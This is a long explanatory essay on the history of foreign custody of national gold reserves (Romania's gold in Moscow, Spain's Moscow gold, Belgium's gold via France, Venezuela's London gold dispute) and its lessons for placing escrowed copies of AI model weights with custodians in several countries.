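# How states spread gold reserves among custodians, and what this implies for placing copies of AI model weights

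## Why states keep reserves abroad, and why AI weights raise a similar question

Many states keep part of their gold in other countries, most of it in vaults beneath the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the Bank of England. The state or central bank that deposits the gold (the depositor) still owns it while another institution (the custodian) stores it. The practice is more than a century old and mostly uneventful, but it has sometimes gone badly wrong, and depositors who lost faith in a custodian have moved their gold home or to another country. Governments that rely on foreign artificial intelligence now face a choice that looks similar. A few companies in a few countries hold the files that make the leading AI models work, and a government that fears losing access may want copies stored elsewhere. The history of gold reserves shows what can happen when an owner spreads something valuable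 among foreign custodians.

### What reserves are for

A country pays for imports and foreign debts in foreign currency. When its earnings from abroad fall short, its central bank can cover the gap from reserves. It can also sell reserves to buy its own currency when the exchange rate is falling. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) sets the rules for how countries account for reserves. Its *Functional Categories in External Accounts*, a draft chapter of its statistics manual, defines reserve assets as foreign assets that the monetary authorities control and that are "readily available" to them. A central bank should be able to turn such an asset into foreign currency very quickly and at little cost, though the draft sets no deadline. Gold qualifies wherever it is stored, but no asset qualifies if someone has blocked its use, even if nobody disputes who owns it.

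Gold pays no interest, its price is volatile and it costs money to store, as the ECB's *The international role of the euro, June 2026* (2026) points out. It still made up 27% of the world's official reserves at the end of 2025, more than US Treasury securities at 22%. Most of the recent rise in its share comes from a higher gold price; at the price of two years earlier, the share would have been 16%. Part of the appeal is that a gold bar, unlike a dollar deposit, is not somebody's promise to pay. Central banks say in surveys that they hold gold partly as a hedge against geopolitical trouble, and they do use it. After war broke out in the Middle East in 2026, Türkiye's central bank sold or lent about 130 tonnes to defend the lira and meet soaring energy bills.

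### How the gold came to New York, London and Paris

Much of the gold abroad never left the place where its owner acquired it. West Germany is the clearest example because it had no gold in 1950. Under the Bretton Woods system, the currency agreement of 1944, other currencies had a fixed rate against the dollar, and the United States had to give foreign central banks gold for their dollars at $35 an ounce. German exporters earned dollars, which the central bank could swap for gold in New York. Germany also acquired gold through the European Payments Union, a clearing system in which European states settled a growing part of their trade balances in gold or dollars. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, counts 48.7 million ounces (about 1,500 tonnes) from that source before the union dissolved in 1958. By the end of 1968, German holdings had reached almost 130 million ounces (about 4,000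 tonnes). Thiele (2017), a former member of the Bundesbank's board, writes in *Transparency* that the gold at first stayed where it was, with only 77 tonnes in Frankfurt until 1997.

Leaving gold in a foreign vault made sense so long as other central banks kept gold there too. The Minneapolis Fed's *The World's Goldkeeper* (1991) describes how one country could pay another inside the New York vault by having staff move bars from one locked compartment to another. In London, the bars usually don't move at all. The Bank of England's *Gold* explains that when customers trade, the Bank changes the owner's name in its records. London also has the deepest gold market in the world, so a central bank with bars there can sell or lend them without transporting them.

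A transaction from the 1960s shows how much the location of gold can matter. In 1967 and 1968 private buyers rushed into gold, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, owed large deliveries in London. The United States owned plenty of gold, but too little of it was there. According to the Bundesbank's *From our archive*, the Germans supplied $1 billion of gold in London and received $350 million in New York and $650 million in Ottawa in exchange. At the official price, each side gave up and received roughly 890 tonnes, so the exchange changed only where their gold was held.

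States also kept gold abroad because they feared invasion. New York became a custodian during the First World War. Testa (2018), in *Welcome Remarks at the LBMA/LPPM Precious Metal Conference 2018*, dates the first deposit to 1916, when a European central bank placed $46.8 million in gold coins there. Shipping gold across the Atlantic had become dangerous, so states began to keep gold in New York to settle trade instead of sending it back and forth. Foreign holdings there more than doubled between 1935 and 1940 as another European war approached. Britain attracted gold for a related reason. European states saw it as a stable offshore island, according to *Bank of England Gold Vault*, published by the LBMA, the London bullion market's trade association. For West Germany, the threat came from the east. Frankfurt was not much more than 100 kilometres from the East German border, as The Irish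 Times' *How Germany got its gold back* notes, which made Paris, London and New York seem sensible places to keep bullion.

Some of these reasons no longer apply. The Iron Curtain is gone, and the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold at a fixed price in 1971. Testa puts the New York holdings at 12,000 tons at their peak in 1973 and about 6,200 in 2018. London's market is still a reason to store gold there, and habit probably explains much of the rest. OMFIF's *The custody question* (2026) argues that a reserve manager who sticks with New York or London and turns out to be wrong will have made the same mistake as many others, while one who tries something new and is wrong will be alone. Steven Feldman, who wrote it, runs a company that sells the infrastructure for an alternative, so he has an interest in the argument, but it is a believable description of how cautious institutions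 behave.

This habit may be weakening. In a survey of central banks for the World Gold Council's *Technical and operational considerations of gold reserves management* (2026), 57% of respondents stored gold at the Bank of England and 49% kept at least some at home. One in ten had diversified where they stored gold abroad over the previous twelve months, up from 2% a year earlier. A fifth declined to say where their gold was, up from 8%, so the figures for individual locations are less reliable than they look.

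### What a custodian owes its depositor

Most of this gold is earmarked (or "allocated", as it is called in London), meaning that the custodian sets aside specific, numbered bars for one depositor. The alternative works like a bank balance, in that the custodian owes the depositor a number of ounces and may deliver any bars it likes. The LBMA's *As Safe as the Bank of England* traces the Bank of England's allocated accounts to the early twentieth century, when domestic law forbade many central banks to give up ownership of the particular bars in their reserves. The difference matters most if the custodian gets into financial trouble. Earmarked bars do not appear on the Bank's balance sheet because the Bank does not own them, whereas a depositor with only a claim depends on the custodian's ability to pay.

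The New York Fed's *Gold Custody* (2015) sets out the terms of custody. When gold arrives, staff weigh each bar and compare its markings with the depositor's list, but they do not test whether the bar is gold or how pure it is. The depositor then receives a summary of its holdings once a year and must report any discrepancy with its own records. A depositor can ask for an inspection, but the two sides must agree on its scope in writing, and the New York Fed may set "reasonable" limits. To withdraw gold, the depositor must first get a date approved, then send an authenticated instruction at least three business days ahead and arrange its own transport. A large request may affect which dates are available.

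Custody fees are tiny beside the value of the gold, so they are unlikely to be what keeps it in New York. The Bank of England charges for custody. The New York Fed recovers its storage costs by requiring depositors to keep a minimum cash balance that earns no interest. It also charges handling fees, which in 2015 were $1.75 for each bar released and $2.52 for each bar inspected. A thousand tonnes is roughly 80,000 standard bars, so releasing that much would have cost about $140,000 in fees, before transport and insurance.

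### Owning gold and being able to use it

Gold in a foreign vault is subject to foreign law, and the first worry is that creditors could seize it. A state that defaults on its debts may have judgments against it in a dozen countries, and its reserves would be an obvious target. Central bank immunity, which protects a foreign central bank's property from seizure by courts and creditors, exists to prevent that. Brunk (2023), in *Central Bank Immunity, Sanctions, and Sovereign Wealth Funds*, calls this protection nearly absolute under international law, but notes that courts in Belgium and Sweden have recently denied it to investment funds that a central bank merely manages.

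American law gives foreign central banks' reserves similarly firm protection from creditors. In *Economic Sanctions and the Law of Central Bank Immunity*, Ostrander (2023), writing as the New York Fed's general counsel, explains that Congress worried that central banks would keep their reserves out of the United States if creditors could seize them. Holders of defaulted Argentine bonds tried to seize the reserves that Argentina's central bank kept at the New York Fed. A lower court ruled for the bondholders, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2011.

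Immunity offers much less protection against the host government itself. A US president who declares a national emergency can impose a freeze, an order that leaves ownership unchanged but stops the owner from using or moving the asset. The statute allows confiscation only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked. Brunk argues that immunity does not apply to a freeze at all, because no court is exercising power over the foreign state. Janig, in *State immunity from non-judicial measures of constraint*, treats the question as more open and describes a recent scholarly debate over whether immunity should also restrain governments and legislatures. A depositor would therefore be unwise to rely on immunity for protection from the host government.

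Afghanistan's reserves show that legal protection from private creditors does not guarantee access to the money. The Taliban seized Kabul in August 2021, and in February 2022 President Biden froze everything the Afghan central bank had in the United States. About half, $3.5 billion, then went to a new fund in Switzerland for the benefit of the Afghan people, on the instructions of two individuals whom the State Department had certified as entitled to act for the account. Families of victims of the September 11 attacks, who held judgments against the Taliban, tried to collect from the other half. They relied on a 2002 law that opens a terrorist party's assets to such claims once the government has frozen them, so a freeze can weaken the protection against these creditors. A federal court rejected their claims in February 2023, so the protection held, at least at that stage. The authorities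 in Kabul still could not spend any of the money, which means it did not count as reserves under the IMF's test.

Access can also fail for logistical reasons. During the tariff scare of early 2025, traders hurried to borrow gold from central banks that store bars at the Bank of England, and its staff could not get the bars out fast enough. *Gold dealers sell BOE bullion at discount in tariff turmoil* quotes a former managing director at JPMorgan Chase, who blamed the queues on the Bank not running a commercial vault. Dealers accepted a lower price for gold that was still waiting to be withdrawn.

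### Four ways custody can fail

A depositor can come to grief with a custodian in four ways, and the cases that follow contain examples of each:

- The custodian refuses. It fails to hand over the gold when the owner is entitled to it, either by its own choice or because its government has ordered it not to.
- Somebody conquers or coerces the custodian. It may be perfectly loyal to the depositor and still have an occupying army in the building.
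- The custodian loses the gold or misstates the holding. With one summary a year and no test of purity on arrival, a depositor who never inspects is taking a good deal on trust. Germany's federal auditors complained in 2012 that nobody had ever fully checked the country's gold abroad, according to IOL's *Bundesbank brings gold reserves home*.
- The gold is too far from a market. It is safe and undisputed, and no use in the week when the country needs foreign currency.

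Protecting against one of these risks often increases exposure to another. A foreign government cannot freeze gold held at home, but an invader could seize it, and it may have to be moved before anyone will buy it. In 2012, before Germany brought back a large part of its gold, Thiele said in *‘We had nothing but the best of experiences with our partners’* that gold in a safe at home does not immediately serve as collateral for foreign currency. Spreading gold over several places is the natural compromise, though it helps only if the custodians do not all fail at once.

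### The same question about AI models

The AI models behind today's chatbots and software agents are stored as very long lists of numbers, called model weights. A computer adjusts the weights during training until the model performs well, and afterwards they contain nearly everything that the training produced. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Training a leading model is very expensive, but copying it is cheap because a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a single disk.

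Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, but the companies with the strongest models generally do not. A hospital or ministry abroad never possesses such a model. It sends requests over the internet to computers that the company controls, and it can do so only as long as the company and the government with authority over the company allow it. In June 2026, for example, a US order cut foreign users off from Anthropic's strongest models.

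Such a country is in a weaker position than a state with gold in New York, because it does not own the model it depends on and so cannot ask for the weights back. The closest familiar arrangement is escrow, in which a third party holds something and releases it when agreed conditions are met. Businesses already use escrow for software. The supplier leaves its source code with an escrow agent, and the customer receives the code if the supplier goes bankrupt. An AI developer would place a copy of the weights with a custodian in another country, and the condition for release might be that foreign users have lost access. Unlike a state that deposits gold, the developer would keep its own copy and go on using it. However, the second copy would also give thieves another place to steal the model from.

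If a country depends on a model whose weights are held in one foreign jurisdiction, would copies in several countries protect it? A deposited copy helps only if a custodian releases it when needed, even if a powerful government objects, and the copy then runs. Several custodians in different countries might seem harder to stop than a single one, which might give way under pressure.

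## Gold sent abroad for safety and lost: Romania, Spain and Belgium, 1916–1944

In the winter of 1916, Romania sent its gold to Russia, its only allied neighbour, and it has been trying to get the gold back for more than a century. Spain and Belgium later sent gold abroad to keep it from advancing armies, with very different results.

### Romania's gold in Moscow

Romania joined the First World War on the Allied side in August 1916. The National Bank of Romania immediately lost the gold and currency it had kept at the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, and at other banks in Germany and Austria-Hungary. Its main reserve was in Bucharest. The bank's statutes required it to hold gold worth at least 40% of the banknotes it issued, or 33% in wartime, so losing the reserve would have undermined the currency too. By winter the enemy occupied two-thirds of the country, and the government and the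 central bank had retreated to Iași in the north-east.

Mugur Isărescu, governor of the National Bank of Romania, explained in a 2016 speech why Romania chose Russia. Russia was Romania's only neighboring ally, the queen was a cousin of the tsar, and the Russian envoy lobbied for the plan. Romania also consulted its other allies. Isărescu argues that the gold would have been lost in Bucharest anyway. He is defending his predecessors, but the occupiers did later take over the central bank's building, one floor at a time.

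Romania's paperwork for the gold it sent to Moscow was about as good as it could be. In a protocol signed in Iași in December 1916, the Russian government guaranteed the gold's safe transport, safe storage and return. A train of 17 carriages took 1,738 cases, nearly all full of coins, to Moscow, where the Russians stored them in the Kremlin. Officials spent 19 days checking the cases and certified that the contents matched what the Romanians had declared. A second train followed in July 1917, after the tsar had abdicated and a provisional government had taken over. It carried very little gold but many archives, paintings and other valuables. In all, the National Bank of Romania deposited 91.48 tonnes of fine gold in Moscow.

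The Bolsheviks seized power that autumn, and in January 1918 Romanian troops moved into Bessarabia, a province of the former Russian Empire. Against this background, according to Toader's *Cronica unei absențe de 110 ani* (2026), Lenin's government broke off relations with Romania and seized the treasure, promising to keep it safe "in order to hand it over to the Romanian people". That wording let Moscow decide who represented the Romanian people. But the friendly communist government that ran Romania after the Second World War did not get the gold either. The Soviet Union returned some of the other property in 1935 and 1956, but none of the central bank's reserve. The first shipment brought the bank old banknotes, printing plates, ink and glue, and the second included a famous hoard of ancient gold objects.

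According to Isărescu, the loss was one reason Romania suspended its currency's convertibility into gold, and it forced the country to borrow heavily abroad in 1929. The gold in Moscow was worth about two-thirds of the proceeds of that loan. The central bank carried the gold on its balance sheet as a "disputed claim on foreign parties" until 1929, then listed it as a memorandum item until 1943. The entry disappeared in 1944, when the Red Army arrived.

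Romania still wants the gold back. A joint commission of Romanian and Russian experts, set up after a 2003 treaty, has met five times, most recently in 2019. In March 2024 EU lawmakers passed a non-binding resolution urging Russia to return everything that was missing and asking the European Commission to raise the matter with Moscow once political dialogue resumes. According to the European Parliament's *Return of Romanian national treasure illegally appropriated by Russia* (2024), the commission's Russian members had accepted Romania's documents as authentic and as having the status of an international treaty. A Romanian member proposed the resolution with the central bank's backing, so this is largely Romania's account of the meetings. A Russian presidential envoy, Mikhail Shvydkoy, rejected the claim on the day of the vote. TASS's *Russia slams EP resolution on return of Romanian gold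 as illegitimate* quotes him as calling settlements with Romania "a thing of the past". AP's *Russia should return Romania's gold sent to Moscow during World War I* gave Romania little chance of recovering anything.

The campaign has since moved to the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of European states concerned with human rights and the rule of law. In June 2026, 25 members of its parliamentary assembly (PACE) signed a motion, *Restitution of the Romanian Treasure withheld by the Russian Federation* (2026), which values the gold at about €11.47 billion. The assembly had not debated it by October. Its legal committee was expected to choose someone to prepare a report in December, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Tezaurul României de la Moscova, adus în atenția Consiliului Europei* (2026).

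### Spain's gold and the price of Soviet arms

When civil war broke out in Spain in July 1936, the Bank of Spain held the fourth-largest gold reserve of any central bank. In September, as General Franco's rebels advanced on Madrid, the elected Republican government moved the gold from the city to the naval base at Cartagena. In October, Francisco Largo Caballero's government, with Juan Negrín as finance minister, agreed to send three-quarters of the reserve to the Soviet Union, according to the Virtual Museum of the Spanish Civil War's *Spanish Gold in Moscow*. Four Soviet ships left Cartagena on 25 October with 510 tonnes of gold, which Time magazine valued at $566 million.

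Besides safety, the Republic needed weapons, and an international policy of non-intervention had left it with few places to buy them. According to Euronews (2026), drawing on the historian Magdalena Garrido Caballero, the shipment was meant to pay for arms, supplies and military assistance. The remaining 193 tonnes of the reserve went to France, where the government exchanged it for currency, according to Wikipedia's *Moscow gold (Spain)*. This is consistent with the government spending its reserve rather than storing it until peace returned.

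After Franco won the war in 1939, his dictatorship described the loss of the gold as a robbery. It claimed that Moscow had forced its help on the Republic, plundered the Bank of Spain and tried to turn the country into a Soviet state. Medina's *El oro que fue a Moscú*, a Spanish press article, instead treats the gold as entrusted property that the custodian kept. The article opens with a passage from the Soviet criminal code, which made it an offence to keep, for profit, property entrusted for a particular purpose.

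The historian Ángel Viñas has studied the subject for more than four decades. A review of his book *Oro, guerra, diplomacia* (2023) in *Historia Contemporánea* credits his early work with making it possible to challenge the story of plunder, which it calls one of the dictatorship's most persistent myths. Garrido Caballero (2008), in *El “Oro de Moscú” en la propaganda franquista*, also separates historians' findings from the regime's propaganda, and describes the gold as paying for the defence of a lawfully formed government.

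The case that Spain bought Soviet arms with its gold is stronger than the case that the Soviets stole it. The Republic chose to send the gold, had an urgent reason to do so and received military help. Still, it may have paid too much. The Soviet Union held the gold, bought it and sold the weapons, and the Republic had almost no alternative, so it could not bargain well over arms prices or exchange rates. Whether Spain got fair value depends on the prices and rates the Soviets applied.

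Whether the Spanish government had the legal power to send the gold away is also disputed, and Cancio (2011) examines the question in *Mariano Granados de Aguirre y la cobertura legal del traslado*. If it lacked that power, the complaint is at least partly against the Spanish government itself.

### Belgium's gold under two occupations

In December 1938, before the Second World War began, Georges Janssen, governor of Belgium's central bank, proposed keeping a third of its gold at home, a third in Britain and a third in North America. The plan met objections in the cabinet, according to *A Small Nation in the Turmoil of the Second World War* (Van der Wee and Verbreyt, 2009). The law required the bank to hold gold against its banknotes, and ministers feared that Germany would treat large shipments to Britain and the United States as a breach of Belgian neutrality. Belgium had also stopped paying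 its American debts from the First World War, and Washington might freeze or even confiscate gold held in the United States in retaliation.

Belgium sent part of the reserve to London and New York anyway. In November 1939, when a German attack seemed imminent, it started moving the gold still in Belgium to France. The central bank's supervisory council asked in April 1940 whether the United States would be safer, but by then shipping and insurance cost too much. Just before Germany invaded in May 1940, about 46% of the bank's gold abroad by value was in London, 31% in France and 22% in New York, with a little in South Africa.

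Janssen had wanted the Banque de France, the French central bank, to accept the deposit as earmarked gold. The French refused because they had no time to check what was in the crates. They acknowledged only the number of crates they had received with the seals intact, and took the Belgians' word for the contents.

As German troops advanced through France in June 1940, the French navy loaded 4,944 crates, containing about 198 tonnes of Belgian gold, onto a ship at Lorient. Belgium expected the gold to go to the United States, but the ship took it to Dakar in French West Africa. The colonial authorities then moved it inland to Kayes, some 500 kilometres away. According to the National Bank of Belgium's *Belgian gold in the hands of foreigners*, the Belgians formally declared the French central bank in default, but this had no immediate effect.

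France had meanwhile signed an armistice. Germany occupied the north, and a French government based in Vichy ran the south and most of the colonies. In August German negotiators found out where the gold was. Von Becker, the German commissioner who supervised Belgium's banks, asked Janssen, who was back in occupied Brussels, to request its return. Janssen wrote one letter asking the Banque de France to send the gold to Brussels. In a second letter, addressed to von Becker, he insisted that the first could go to Paris only after the Germans had accepted that the Belgian central bank would be free to use the gold. Von Becker sent the French copies of both letters after deleting the passage that made the request conditional.

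Von Becker then negotiated in Janssen's place at Wiesbaden, where the Germans and the French were discussing the armistice terms. He signed the agreement of 29 October 1940 on behalf of Belgium's central bank, while another German commissioner signed for the Banque de France. Janssen's secretary travelled to Paris and discovered the altered copy. Janssen refused to recognise the agreement on the advice of Belgian lawyers, who held that von Becker could not bind the bank. The French central bankers privately promised to release the gold only at the Belgian bank's express request.

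The Germans bypassed the two central banks and went to the Vichy government. The two sides discussed lower payments for the occupation and the possible release of 150,000 French prisoners of war, and Pierre Laval and other ministers agreed to hand over the gold. The directors of the Banque de France protested that they could release it only if the depositor asked voluntarily. The finance minister agreed with their legal argument but said greater interests were at stake. The directors gave in but demanded a state guarantee to cover the bank's risks. The minister granted it on 12 December 1940, the day after French and German representatives signed the protocol for the handover.

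Pressure of this kind does not always succeed. Romania held three tonnes of gold for Poland's central bank during the same war and, according to Isărescu, returned all of it. The Banque de France had a harder task, because its own government had changed its position and it could not be sure that messages from Brussels were genuine. Belgium had tried to guard against this danger with a royal decree of February 1940, which barred officials in occupied territory from making commitments abroad on behalf of the state or their institutions. The French later replied that Janssen had gone back to Brussels with the Belgian government's full authority, so even a rule written for this situation left room for dispute about who could give instructions.

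French reluctance did slow the delivery, and so did the route. Much of the gold travelled from Kayes by train, then by boat down the Niger, by truck across the Sahara and by rail to Algiers, and aircraft took it on to Marseille. Drought had lowered the river so far that it took 160 local men to keep the boats afloat. The last of the gold left Africa in May 1942. Hermann Göring, who ran Germany's economic plan, confiscated the gold in Berlin. The Germans melted down the bars, stamped the new ones with the dates 1936 and 1937 to hide their origin, and used the gold mainly to get hard currency for imports from neutral countries.

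### Why France could repay Belgium

In January 1941 Janssen's secretary sent a coded telegram to Georges Theunis, who represented Belgium's interests in the United States, telling him that the Belgian gold was going to Berlin and that he should go after the French gold at the New York Fed. In the code, the Belgian gold was a family named Jaunet, travelling through Algiers and Marseille to relatives called Germain. The French gold was the family's French branch in New York, which needed to be detained.

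Theunis sued the Banque de France in New York on 5 February and obtained an order blocking its gold there. When the news reached Paris, the French governor was about to sign a written promise that his bank remained liable for the Belgian deposit. He withdrew it, saying that the bank could not risk having to repay the gold twice. Belgium lost a useful document, but the order put a large amount of French gold beyond the bank's reach. Central bank immunity would probably make such an order much harder to obtain today.

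The court never decided the case. A hearing began in April 1943, but the judges suspended it because the war prevented the French from calling witnesses or producing evidence. In 1944 the provisional French government offered to guarantee the debt. The Belgian finance minister, Camille Gutt, refused because a later government might ignore the promise, and insisted that the Banque de France remain the debtor. After the liberation of Paris that August, France urgently wanted to import American goods and needed its gold released. Under an agreement reached in October, the Banque de France handed over 198,434 kilograms of fine gold at the New York Fed on 22 December 1944.

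The Germans had melted Belgium's bars, but the Banque de France could replace them from its own reserve, because a kilogram of fine gold was worth the same whichever bar it came from. If an AI model's weights were stolen, giving the developer another copy would not undo the theft. Repayment also depended on the custodian surviving with enough gold of its own. The Banque de France had survived the occupation, and part of its reserve was in New York, where the Germans could not take it.

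The Allies pooled the gold they found in Germany, and neutral countries such as Switzerland added more. The Banque de France recovered about 130 tonnes from this pool and bore the remaining loss of roughly 68 tonnes. Belgium had gone without the gold for four years, but because it had spread its reserves, the gold it held elsewhere kept it solvent until France repaid it. Its central bank lent about 10 billion francs to the government in exile in London, which used some of the money to support the Allied forces.

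Better documents would not have changed much. Romania had a state guarantee and a complete inventory, while Belgium had little more than a receipt for sealed boxes. The Banque de France did not want to keep Belgium's gold. It surrendered the crates under orders, and once France was free it cared about its reputation and wanted access to its own reserve. The Soviet government had a use for the gold it seized from Romania and the gold it received from Spain. If the Spanish Republic got the weapons it was paying for, it had no loss to recover, except perhaps an overcharge. Romania plainly did suffer a loss, and Russia could repay it in gold, but Romania has never had leverage comparable to the French gold in New York. The motion before the Council of Europe's assembly is an attempt to find some, since it proposes exploring whether frozen Russian state assets could be used as compensation.

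## Venezuela since 2011: gold brought home, and gold left in London

Romania, Spain and Belgium sent gold abroad to keep it from an army, but Venezuela brought gold home in peacetime in 2011 because its president, Hugo Chávez, did not trust the countries that stored it. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Midas touch*, foreign banks then held about 211 of Venezuela's 365 tonnes, and the Bank of England had held 99 tonnes since 1980. Chávez announced in August that he wanted the gold back. He also planned to move more than $6 billion of other reserves out of Britain, Switzerland and elsewhere to China, Russia, Brazil and other countries.

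Most of the gold went to Caracas, but some stayed in London, where two rival boards of the central bank later claimed it. Venezuela's experience therefore allows a comparison between gold held at home and gold held abroad during the same political crisis.

### Flying 160 tonnes to Caracas

Chávez called the repatriation a "sovereign" step that would protect the reserves from economic turmoil in the United States and Europe. Miningmx's *First repatriated gold lands in Venezuela* describes other motives that observers suspected. Some critics thought he feared an asset freeze like the one imposed on his ally Muammar Gaddafi in Libya. Venezuela had also nationalised oil projects run by big US companies, and creditors might try to seize Venezuelan assets after arbitration over such cases. Central bank immunity already protected the gold considerably against creditors, but much less against a freeze.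 Chávez also faced an election in October 2012. When the first bars arrived on 25 November 2011, crowds lined the road to the central bank and sang in his support.

The operation was fairly quick, although experts had warned that it would be risky, slow and expensive. The last 14 tonnes landed on 30 January 2012, a month later than a government source had predicted, and the central bank announced that it had brought back 160 tonnes "quickly, safely and efficiently", according to Central Banking's *Venezuela completes repatriation of gold reserves*. The same government source had put the total cost at no more than $9 million, or roughly a tenth of one per cent of the gold's value, which was about $8.7 billion at the price on the day of the first shipment. The source, an anonymous official, gave this figure before the flights had finished and did not explain what it included. Even if the true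 cost was several times higher, it was small compared with the value of the gold.

The central bank spread the risk by flying the gold in 23 shipments. Manly, in *Venezuela's Gold Reserves*, points out that the type of aircraft that brought the last shipment could carry 89 tonnes, so two flights would have been enough. He suspects that insurers wanted smaller loads, or that the gold became available only in batches. Manly writes for a bullion dealer, and some of his account is guesswork, but the second explanation is plausible because five commercial banks had borrowed part of the gold held abroad and had to find bars before they could return any. For the loaned gold, repatriation replaced the banks' promises with metal that Venezuela held itself.

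About 50 tonnes stayed at the Bank of England. Nelson Merentes, who ran Venezuela's central bank, said the country needed to keep accounts open abroad for international financial operations. This was sensible, since foreign banks lend more readily against gold in London than against gold in Caracas. More than 60% of Venezuela's international reserves were in gold, so the country had relatively little else to use if it ran short of dollars.

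### What became of the gold at home

Chávez's rivals accused him of planning to sell the bars to pay for his election campaign. He dismissed this, joking that people expected him to take the gold to the presidential palace and give it to Cuba. He died in March 2013, and his successor, Nicolás Maduro, soon began to use the reserve to raise money.

By November 2013 the central bank was discussing a gold swap with Goldman Sachs, according to Manly, and it later agreed one with Citibank. In such a swap, a central bank hands over gold for dollars and promises to buy the gold back later. If it cannot repay the dollars, the lender keeps the gold. Venezuela also entered into a gold swap with Deutsche Bank between 2015 and 2017, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Deutsche Bank AG, London Branch v Central Bank of Venezuela*.

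Venezuela also sold gold outright. After the oil price collapsed in 2014, it shipped bars to Switzerland, and later to Turkey and the United Arab Emirates as US sanctions tightened. By 2018 its official gold reserve was about 161 tonnes, according to the World Gold Council, less than half of what it had owned in 2011. Venezuela clearly did not keep all the repatriated gold that Chávez had paraded through Caracas, but the exports do not show exactly what happened to those bars, because some of the exported gold came from Venezuelan mines and the swaps account for part of the fall in reserves.

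Selling reserves in a crisis is a legitimate use of them, but Venezuela's sales were worrying because nobody independent of the government could examine or stop them. The opposition claimed victory in the December 2015 elections for the National Assembly, Venezuela's legislature. In August 2016 the Supreme Tribunal of Justice, the country's highest constitutional court, declared all the Assembly's decisions void for as long as it defied the court's rulings on four disputed seats. When Maduro appointed a new central bank president in June 2018, the Assembly declared the appointment unconstitutional, but the tribunal overruled it, so the Assembly could not stop Maduro from choosing who ran the central bank and its vault.

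The gold would probably not have been safer from the government in London at first, because a custodian follows the instructions of the depositor's authorised officials and does not ask whether they are spending the money wisely. The London holding also shrank, from about 50 tonnes in 2012 to 31 tonnes, and Manly describes it as playing a large part in Venezuela's international borrowing.

The gold's location began to matter in 2019, when other countries began to dispute who governed Venezuela. Maduro's government could still fly bars out of Caracas, but it could no longer use the 31 tonnes in London. Those bars are still there and are now worth roughly $4 billion, about twice their value during the earlier court proceedings, according to *Venezuela Gold Doubles in Value in London* (Martinez, 2026). Foreign custody prevented the government from spending part of the reserve, though nobody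 had designed it for that purpose. It also left Venezuela without that money during a pandemic and an earthquake.

### Two boards, one account

The dispute grew out of the May 2018 presidential election, which Maduro claimed to have won and the British government considered deeply flawed. Maduro took the oath for a second term on 10 January 2019. Five days later the National Assembly announced that he had usurped the office and that its own president, Juan Guaidó, was the country's interim president. Britain and several EU states gave Maduro eight days to call new elections. He did not, and on 4 February Britain recognised Guaidó.

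The Assembly then passed a law, the Transition Statute, that allowed Guaidó to appoint special boards to protect state property abroad. In July 2019 he appointed one for the central bank. The Supreme Tribunal had already annulled the statute, and within a week it annulled the appointment too. The central bank now had two boards, which English judges called the Maduro Board and the Guaidó Board. The first worked for Maduro and ran the bank in Caracas. The second had the backing of Guaidó, whom Britain recognised as president.

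Deutsche Bank was the first to bring the problem to court. It owed the central bank about $120 million from its gold swap and had received conflicting instructions about whom to pay. In May 2019 it asked an English court to appoint receivers, neutral people who would hold the money until somebody settled the question. The swap contract provided for arbitration in London, but the arbitration stalled because nobody knew who was entitled to represent the central bank.

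A year later the Maduro Board sued the Bank of England for failing to follow its instructions about the gold, then worth about $1.95 billion. The board asked for a quick hearing because of the Covid-19 pandemic. The Bank had also received conflicting instructions, so it asked the court which board to obey. If it had released the gold to the wrong board, the other could still have claimed it from the Bank. The Banque de France had the same fear about the Belgian gold in 1941.

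The custodian agreed that the gold belonged to Venezuela's central bank, but for the people running the bank in Caracas, the effect was much the same as a refusal to release it. Central bank immunity was little help, because it does not settle which of two boards represents the bank.

### How the English courts chose between them

As a first step, a judge wrote to the foreign secretary in February 2020 to ask whom Britain recognised as Venezuela's head of state and as its head of government. The Foreign Office replied by repeating the February 2019 statement, which recognised Guaidó as "constitutional interim President of Venezuela, until credible presidential elections can be held".

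In July 2020 the High Court held that this answer was conclusive and decided the preliminary questions in the Guaidó Board's favour. The Court of Appeal disagreed in October. It thought Britain might have recognised Guaidó as the person entitled to be president while accepting that Maduro actually exercised some or all of a president's powers. Britain had kept its ambassador in Caracas, Maduro's ambassador remained in London, and the British government had declined to give Guaidó's representative diplomatic status. The court wanted the Foreign Office to answer further questions.

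In the UK Supreme Court's *“Maduro Board” of the Central Bank of Venezuela v “Guaidó Board”* (2021), five judges unanimously rejected that approach. They started from the "one voice" principle, under which courts accept the government's statement about who is a foreign head of state as conclusive. Courts do this because foreign policy belongs to the government, and Britain would be in an awkward position if its ministers dealt with one president while its judges obeyed another. One of the first cases on the principle, from 1804, also involved the Bank of England. It arose from the revolution in Switzerland, and the judge said that a court could not take notice of a foreign government that Britain had not recognised.

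Applying the principle, the judges found the Foreign Office's letter clear. Venezuela has only one president, so recognising Guaidó meant not recognising Maduro. They held that the Court of Appeal should not have looked beyond the letter to evidence about embassies and ambassadors. The Maduro Board had relied on cases from the 1930s in which Britain recognised two authorities at once, such as the Italian occupiers of Ethiopia and the emperor they had driven out. The judges answered that the government itself had distinguished between legal and actual rulers in those cases, but had not done so for Venezuela.

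Under the act of state doctrine, English courts do not normally question the validity of a foreign government's official acts inside its own territory. Guaidó, whom Britain recognised as president, had issued his appointments to the central bank's board from Caracas, so an English court would ordinarily treat them as valid without asking whether they complied with Venezuelan law.

However, Venezuela's highest court had declared the appointments void, and the act of state doctrine does not cover foreign court rulings. The judges compared this with an American president's order that the US Supreme Court had struck down. An English court that accepted the Supreme Court's ruling would be following an American court's decision, not interfering in American affairs. The judges therefore sent the case back to the Commercial Court, part of the High Court, to decide whether English law should recognise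 the Venezuelan rulings. But they said an English court could not give effect to a ruling to the extent that it rested on the view that Guaidó was not president, because that would contradict the British government.

This limit left the Maduro Board with little to argue, because it could rely on the Venezuelan rulings only if their reasoning did not depend on the point that Britain had settled against it. In July 2022 the High Court refused to recognise the rulings (*Deutsche Bank AG London Branch v Central Bank of Venezuela*, 2022), and the Maduro Board appealed.

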